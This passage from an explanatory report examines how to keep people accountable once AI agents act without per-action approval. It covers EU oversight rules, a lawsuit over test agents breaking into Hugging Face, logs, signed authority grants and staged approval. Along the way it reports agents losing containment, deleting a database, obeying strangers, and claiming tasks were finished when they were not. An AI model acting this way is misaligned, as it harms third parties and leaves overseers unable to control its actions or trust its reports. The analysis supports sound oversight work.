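No firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, and Mills does not conclude that the regime has failed. Firms wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when an agent acts with little or no approval. Better tests before and after deployment could supply part of the answer, and future models may be less opaque. The review also gives a good reason for keeping individuals accountable in a technological race. A firm can treat fines as a cost of doing business, which is harder for a manager whose own career is at stake. This partly answers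 DeBardeleben's worry that an agent has nothing to lose, because the person who sets the agent's limits has something to lose.

The FCA's board and executive still have to decide what to do with the recommendations. In the meantime, managers must judge for themselves which steps are reasonable. Reed and colleagues note that no governance system can prevent every failure, and that regulators often soften seemingly absolute duties by going easier on firms that followed official guidance. Until such guidance exists for autonomous agents, cautious managers may keep more approvals than they need, and less cautious ones may learn that their steps were unreasonable only after something goes wrong.

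### The EU's duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. They would not normally cover an agent that refunds coats.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

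Article 26 binds the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, check that any input data it controls is suitable, monitor the system and keep its logs. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend use as absolute, while most of the others only require suitable care.

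Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a company may be able to comply by having people monitor the system, if they can actually step in. A bank that stopped requiring approval for a lending agent's actions would have to show that the people monitoring the agent had the skill and authority to stop it.

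Reed and colleagues criticise the Act for encouraging box-ticking. An inspector can easily confirm that a bank has appointed and trained an overseer. It is much harder to find out whether that person would notice a bad decision, so someone who approves nearly everything could pass the inspection.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The start date affects whether someone can rely on these duties after an accident in 2026. Even once the duties apply, they mainly concern companies and regulators. The EU dropped a separate directive on liability for AI, so people who are harmed still depend largely on national law and the new product rules.

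### California's case against OpenAI

A San Francisco case may show how a court treats harmful actions that no human directed. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July break-in at Hugging Face by agents the company was testing. OpenAI had said the incident showed that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

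The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta doesn't try to find a person who approved the attack, and instead makes a legal version of the argument from control at the moment of deployment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If those incidents gave the company warning, it will struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

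OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it could hurt OpenAI on the question of foreseeability, because a careful company would expect a problem that the whole industry knows about.

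California is suing over unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community, so the case won't settle how negligence law treats agents. The state wants court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also unclear how much section 1714.46 will matter, because that statute concerns harm to the plaintiff and the plaintiff here is the state. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on them in November.

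## What can replace approval of each action

A court can hold a company liable without knowing whether anyone approved what its agent did. But somebody still has to find out whose agent it was, what it did and who set it to work. When people stop approving each action, that information has to come from other records.

### Action logs

An action log lists an agent's tool calls and their results. It identifies the agent and usually the account that started the run.

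Good logs can take little storage and computing time. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a prototype that turns a coding agent's raw records into a tamper-evident log. Each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. Khan and K S ran the prototype on 45 sessions recorded on the first author's workstation between April and October 2026. The log took up a fifth of the space of the raw records, and checking all of it took a third of a second. An outside party should keep a copy of the latest hash, because a person who controls the whole file could alter an entry and recompute the hashes that follow.

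The same sessions show why a log shouldn't simply copy what the agent reports. In about 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%), it handed control back without running the program, a test or any other check after its last edit. An episode lasts from one human prompt to the next. The agent also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files for them, and for 186 of those it ran no check between the edit and the mark. The unchecked code wasn't necessarily wrong, and the developer may have tested it later. The sessions also came from a single developer, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

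Detailed logs can expose secrets. In 16 of the 45 sessions, Khan and K S found text in the raw records that looked like passwords or other credentials. Their log keeps such text out by omitting all messages, so an investigator could see which file changed and when, but not what the developer had asked for.

### Why a complete log may not settle responsibility

If the shop had kept every record, its log would show that the refund agent picked the later of two delivery dates, but not necessarily why. The governance specialists interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) often valued "decision traces", which include the model's written reasoning, above ordinary logs. These traces give an investigator good leads, but the written reasoning may not be what produced the action. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log,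 which would expose false claims about what the agent did but not about why it did it.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that investigators need two further things: how much each party contributed to the harm, and what that party should have foreseen. They define a party's contribution as

P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's decisions been removed)

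In the refund case, the warehouse had recorded a spare belt as a delivery. Suppose an expert reruns the request many times, and the agent wrongly pays the refund in 90% of runs with that entry and 5% of runs without it. The warehouse's contribution is then 0.85, the difference between the two rates. This figure does not measure whether the warehouse's staff should have expected a wrong refund. Evidence of that would be in emails, training material or the vendor's warnings, which an action log does not contain.

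Hu and colleagues go too far when they call such records the only viable basis for making responsibility "computable and actionable". Dividing responsibility into precise shares may require these records, but people can demand answers without them, as the student could in Baum and colleagues' example of the email agent.

### Verified identities and signed authority

The shop's log may be enough for the shop, but a supplier dealing with an unfamiliar agent needs to know whose agent it is. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend giving agents unique identifiers that others can verify, with credentials that expire and that the agent can't pass on. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests cryptographically so that a website can tell them from an impostor's. But the website would probably still have to ask OpenAI which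 customer was using the agent.

A cryptographic key proves only that somebody has the key. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't show who is operating the agent or whether someone has replaced the agent's code. The paper's prototype ties each agent to a person whose identity has been verified, checks that person's biometric data before the agent will run, and produces a mathematical proof that the running program is the registered one. If GitHub had required something like this, Scott Shambaugh could have found out who was running MJ Rathbun, but the system would not have shown whether the operator was paying attention when the agent published its attack.

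A verified identity also doesn't establish what the agent was allowed to do. According to Bengio and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and instead carry a signed grant that names the person they act for and lists their permissions. The refund agent's grant might name the shop's manager and allow refunds of up to £100 until the end of June. The payment system could then have refused the £180 refund automatically.

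If the grant had allowed £200, it would show only that the manager had permitted payments of that size, perhaps months earlier. A broad grant is therefore poor evidence that the manager decided on any one payment. It can also be dangerous, as when PocketOS's agent used a valid token to delete the database.

Even a genuine agent with a valid grant may be following a stranger's instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and people could exploit them by posing as an owner. Several agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. When an agent obeys a stranger, its identity leads the investigator to an owner who never asked for the action. Shapira and colleagues regard responsibility for the resulting harm as unresolved, since the owner chose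 the agent's permissions and the model's developer shaped how it responds to strangers. A log that separates verified names from names somebody typed would at least show that another person was involved.

### A named owner for each agent

A company can also keep a register that names an owner for each of its agents. Nearly all of the ten specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted to start by listing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. At some companies, employees had created thousands of agents with tools that require little programming. These agents usually inherit their creator's access. One interviewee in healthcare said that a colleague with no right to see patients' records could see them through an agent built by someone who had that right.

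Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives, and 76% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Their survey shows that companies want these records, but not that the records prevent harm or help anyone identify who is responsible.

A register fails if the owner has left the company or has no control over the agent. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a named person should be behind every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. That person needs real authority to decide, and there must also be a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested. The paper is mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI, but its conditions also suit a shop. If the shop's register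 lists Joan Pike as the refund agent's owner, the shop should test this by asking her to stop the agent one afternoon.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a record is of little use unless the explanation can lead to a correction or, where warranted, a sanction. They would judge the decision by what the owner knew at the time, because punishing every bad outcome makes people defensive. They compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An agent's owner might similarly bring back hundreds of pointless approvals to avoid being the only person recorded as responsible.

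### Approving plans and high-risk actions

When someone approves a plan, it is clear who chose the approach. In the coat example, the manager would have had to realize beforehand that the plan needed to specify which delivery date counts when an order has two. Plans work better when the person can also set limits that the software enforces, so that the agent must get approval again before taking a step outside them.

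Most official and industry guidance recommends keeping approvals for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. The record then shows who approved each of those actions, and whoever set the threshold is responsible for everything below it. The shop might require Pike's approval for any refund above £100. She would see the £180 payment, but the agent could still make 300 wrong refunds of £90 each, a loss of £27,000, without her approval. A daily limit on total refunds would catch that. The rule should also use facts the agent can't misread. If the agent itself rated the risk of each refund, it would have rated the coat as a routine return inside the 30-day window.

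The threshold can move as evidence accumulates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another, and keeping some approvals permanently. It also distinguishes reviews that can stop an action from reviews that only record an objection. If the payment system logs Pike's refusal but carries on, the shop still loses the money.

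### Following one order through a chain of agents

Suppose the shop's manager tells a stock agent to keep the shop supplied with spare belts and spend no more than £2,000 a week. The stock agent creates a buying agent and asks it for "400 belts, packs of ten". The buying agent passes these words to a sourcing agent run by another company. The sourcing agent takes them to mean 400 packs and orders 4,000 belts from a wholesaler for £6,000. The wholesaler won't take the belts back.

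An investigator working backwards from the wholesaler would need these records:

| Step | Record needed | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing agent to wholesaler | The order, signed with a verified identity | Which company's agent placed it |
| Buying agent to sourcing agent | The request as sent and as received, with the grant of authority attached | That the shop's agent asked, in which words and with what spending limit |
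| Stock agent to buying agent | The buying agent's instructions and permissions, kept after it has shut down | Which agent created it and whether the £2,000 limit was passed on |
| Manager to stock agent | The signed instruction and the register entry as they stood that day | Who set the goal and the limit, and who owned the agent |

Suppose the records show that the stock agent never passed on the spending limit. The manager authorised £2,000, and nobody authorised the other £4,000. The manager should explain why the stock agent could create another agent without the limit, and the sourcing company should explain why it accepted a request with no limit attached. Reid and colleagues distinguish the cause of an outcome from the authority for it. That distinction matters here because the ambiguous phrase caused the mistake, but the missing limit allowed the order to exceed £2,000.

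Reid and colleagues say that a new agent should generally receive only part of its parent's permissions. They warn that agents tend to assume a request from another agent is authorised, so authority should be checked at each step against the person's original instructions. They also recommend fixed fields for messages between agents. A form with separate boxes for the number of belts and the size of a pack would probably have prevented this order.

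Timestamps are a poor substitute for these records. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had written. The typical gap between writing and reading was nearly nine days. A rule that linked two sessions when the second began within ten minutes of the first ending identified only six of these pairs.

The shop controls the last two steps in the table, so it can insist on good records there. For the other two, it depends on businesses that have their own systems and may want to keep their logs private. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish between agents controlled by one organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A contract with the sourcing company could require it to keep and share its records, but if the buying agent had found an unknown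 agent online, the shop might have nobody to ask for records.

### A theorem about the limits of accountability

Complete records might still not be enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that above a certain level of autonomy, no framework can properly assign responsibility to individuals. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a whole to be divided among the people and AI agents involved, on four conditions:

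1. Only those who contributed causally receive a share.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The trouble starts when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. The theorem measures an agent's autonomy, *a*, as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If every AI agent in the loop has autonomy of at least *a*, nobody in the loop can predict their joint result with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second condition, the shares of *n* participants then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). They can't reach 1 if

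*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose Pike corrects the refund agent's decisions, and the agent keeps adapting to her corrections. This loop has two participants, so the threshold is 0.5. If the agent's two numbers are 0.9 and 0.8, its autonomy is their product, 0.72. Pike and the agent can each bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, so at least 0.44 falls to nobody. Better logs wouldn't help unless they also made the agent more predictable, which by this definition would make it less autonomous.

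The theorem assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own, though Tibebu and Shemtaga show that an approximate mixture is enough. It also assumes that the loop settles into one stable result and that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed. These last two assumptions fit many real deployments poorly. The stock agent created a new agent partway through its task, and two agents can amplify each other's errors without ever settling.

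Many deployments also contain no such loop. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three main examples, officials review an AI's drafts but the AI doesn't respond to their decisions, so the theorem doesn't apply. The other two, a hospital and a group of trading agents, have loops but fall below the threshold of 0.67, at 0.175 and 0.62. Tibebu and Shemtaga get a case in which 10% of the responsibility is left over only when they raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.70. Their tests on 3,000 computer-generated networks confirmed that the formulas behave as expected, but nobody has yet measured these quantities in a working deployment.

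The second condition is a bigger problem than any of these assumptions. Suppose a driver overtakes carelessly, with a one in a thousand chance of causing a crash, and a crash results. Under that condition, the driver could bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility, even though no AI was involved. Almost any unlikely accident would leave most of the responsibility with nobody. The proof that full allocation is possible below the threshold avoids this by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1.

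The theorem also concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, so the manager who deployed the refund agent gets no share of the responsibility. And the law doesn't always divide responsibility into parts that add up to a whole. Courts can hold each of several careless parties liable for all of an injury, which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a model for systems above their threshold. Their result is a good reason not to look for a single culprit inside a tight loop of people and agents, but it doesn't weaken the case for questioning whoever set up the loop.

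### What Singapore and NIST have proposed

Official guidance mostly assumes that people can remain accountable if organisations plan for it. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks when they design it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users take responsibility for their part. Bengio and colleagues reported in July 2026 that it also advises developers to give each agent access only to the tools it needs. It extends identity management to agents so that an organisation can track what each one does and establish who is accountable for it. The framework is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring it. Singapore's Cybersecurity Agency has drafted more detailed advice on securing agents.

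Tibebu and Shemtaga object that frameworks like Singapore's provide no test for when meaningful accountability is achievable. Their own threshold is a doubtful test, for the reasons above, but the objection has some merit. A company could assign every agent an owner and still not know whether the owners can control their agents.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as agent identity, authorisation and security. The work Bengio and colleagues describe is mostly preparation. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have suggested several levels of trust for agents that use tools. They have also asked companies how to secure agents, and Google and Amazon's cloud division were among those that replied. The National Cybersecurity Center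 of Excellence has argued that organisations can't get the full benefit of agents until they know how identification and authorisation apply to these systems.

Common standards would help most with the step between the shop's buying agent and the sourcing company, because both sides could read the same signed grant. The standards would not determine who pays for the belts. China's internet regulator has gone further in one respect, calling for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. Looking up the sourcing agent would identify a company to contact, though not necessarily the employee who instructed it.

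### Helping the remaining reviewers

If people approve fewer actions, they need to review those few much better than Anthropic's testers reviewed their prompts. Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both agents and the workplaces that use them.

Some of their proposals deliberately slow the reviewer down. Pike might see the order record and write down whether she would pay before the agent shows its recommendation. She would have a better chance of noticing the older date, and the shop would have evidence of her independent judgment. For an especially risky action, the agent could ask what assumption her approval depends on. In the coat case, an honest answer would be that the delivery date is correct, which might prompt her to check it.

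Other proposals aim to reduce fatigue and maintain skill. Employers could require breaks, divide long periods of supervision between several people, and rotate staff between work with and without AI. Pike might handle every tenth refund without the agent. This would take longer, but she would keep practising the judgement she needs to spot the agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to be people who don't benefit when an action goes ahead. A sales manager whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly is a bad choice to approve the refund agent's decisions. Pike is also a bad choice if the shop judges her by the number of prompts she clears in an hour. The shop could instead reward her for finding errors.

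These are mostly proposals drawn from research on automation, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them together on people supervising agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. A company can measure whether the changes help by planting known errors among the actions under review. If Pike catches only four of twenty planted errors, the shop has good reason to give her a break or more training. The manager also knows that Pike's approvals provide little protection, and would have to explain any decision to keep relying on them. But such tests are a form of surveillance, and staff may reasonably worry that their employer will punish them for the results.

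### Loosening approval in stages

An organisation can also remove approval gradually, and the person who is accountable changes as it does. Suppose a state lets a company's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

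Suppose the AI overlooks an allergy and prescribes a cream that causes a severe rash. If this happens to patient 60, the physician should explain why they approved the prescription. If the allergy was on the screen and there was time to read it, the physician made the mistake too. If the company's software left the allergy out of its summary, the physician was in much the same position as Pike, and the company has more to explain.

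Patient 300 may already be using the cream when the physician sees the case. The physician is now responsible for the review, including how soon it happened and whether anyone told the patient to stop. No person chose this prescription, so the company has to answer for letting its AI issue it. State officials should also be able to explain why 100 patients were enough to end advance approval.

By patient 2,000, probably no physician has looked at the prescription. The physician answers for the cases in the weekly sample and for reporting any problems found there. The company would have to explain how it chose the sample size and what it did about earlier errors. Who is legally liable could differ at each stage, depending on the state's law and the terms of its approval.

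The early stages are likely to reveal common errors but can miss rare ones. If the AI makes a particular mistake with one patient in 50, there is about an 87% chance that it will make it at least once in the first 100 cases, when a physician can still stop it. If a mistake affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it will affect none of the first 500. Suppose the company then treats 200 patients a week and the physician checks 20 of them. The AI would make that rarer mistake about once every five weeks, but the physician's sample would include it only about once a year.

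The short list of skin treatments limits how much damage those unseen errors can do, which would make acne a sensible place to start. But even an excellent record with creams would be weak evidence for letting the same AI prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. For isotretinoin, the company should have to start again with a physician approving every prescription.
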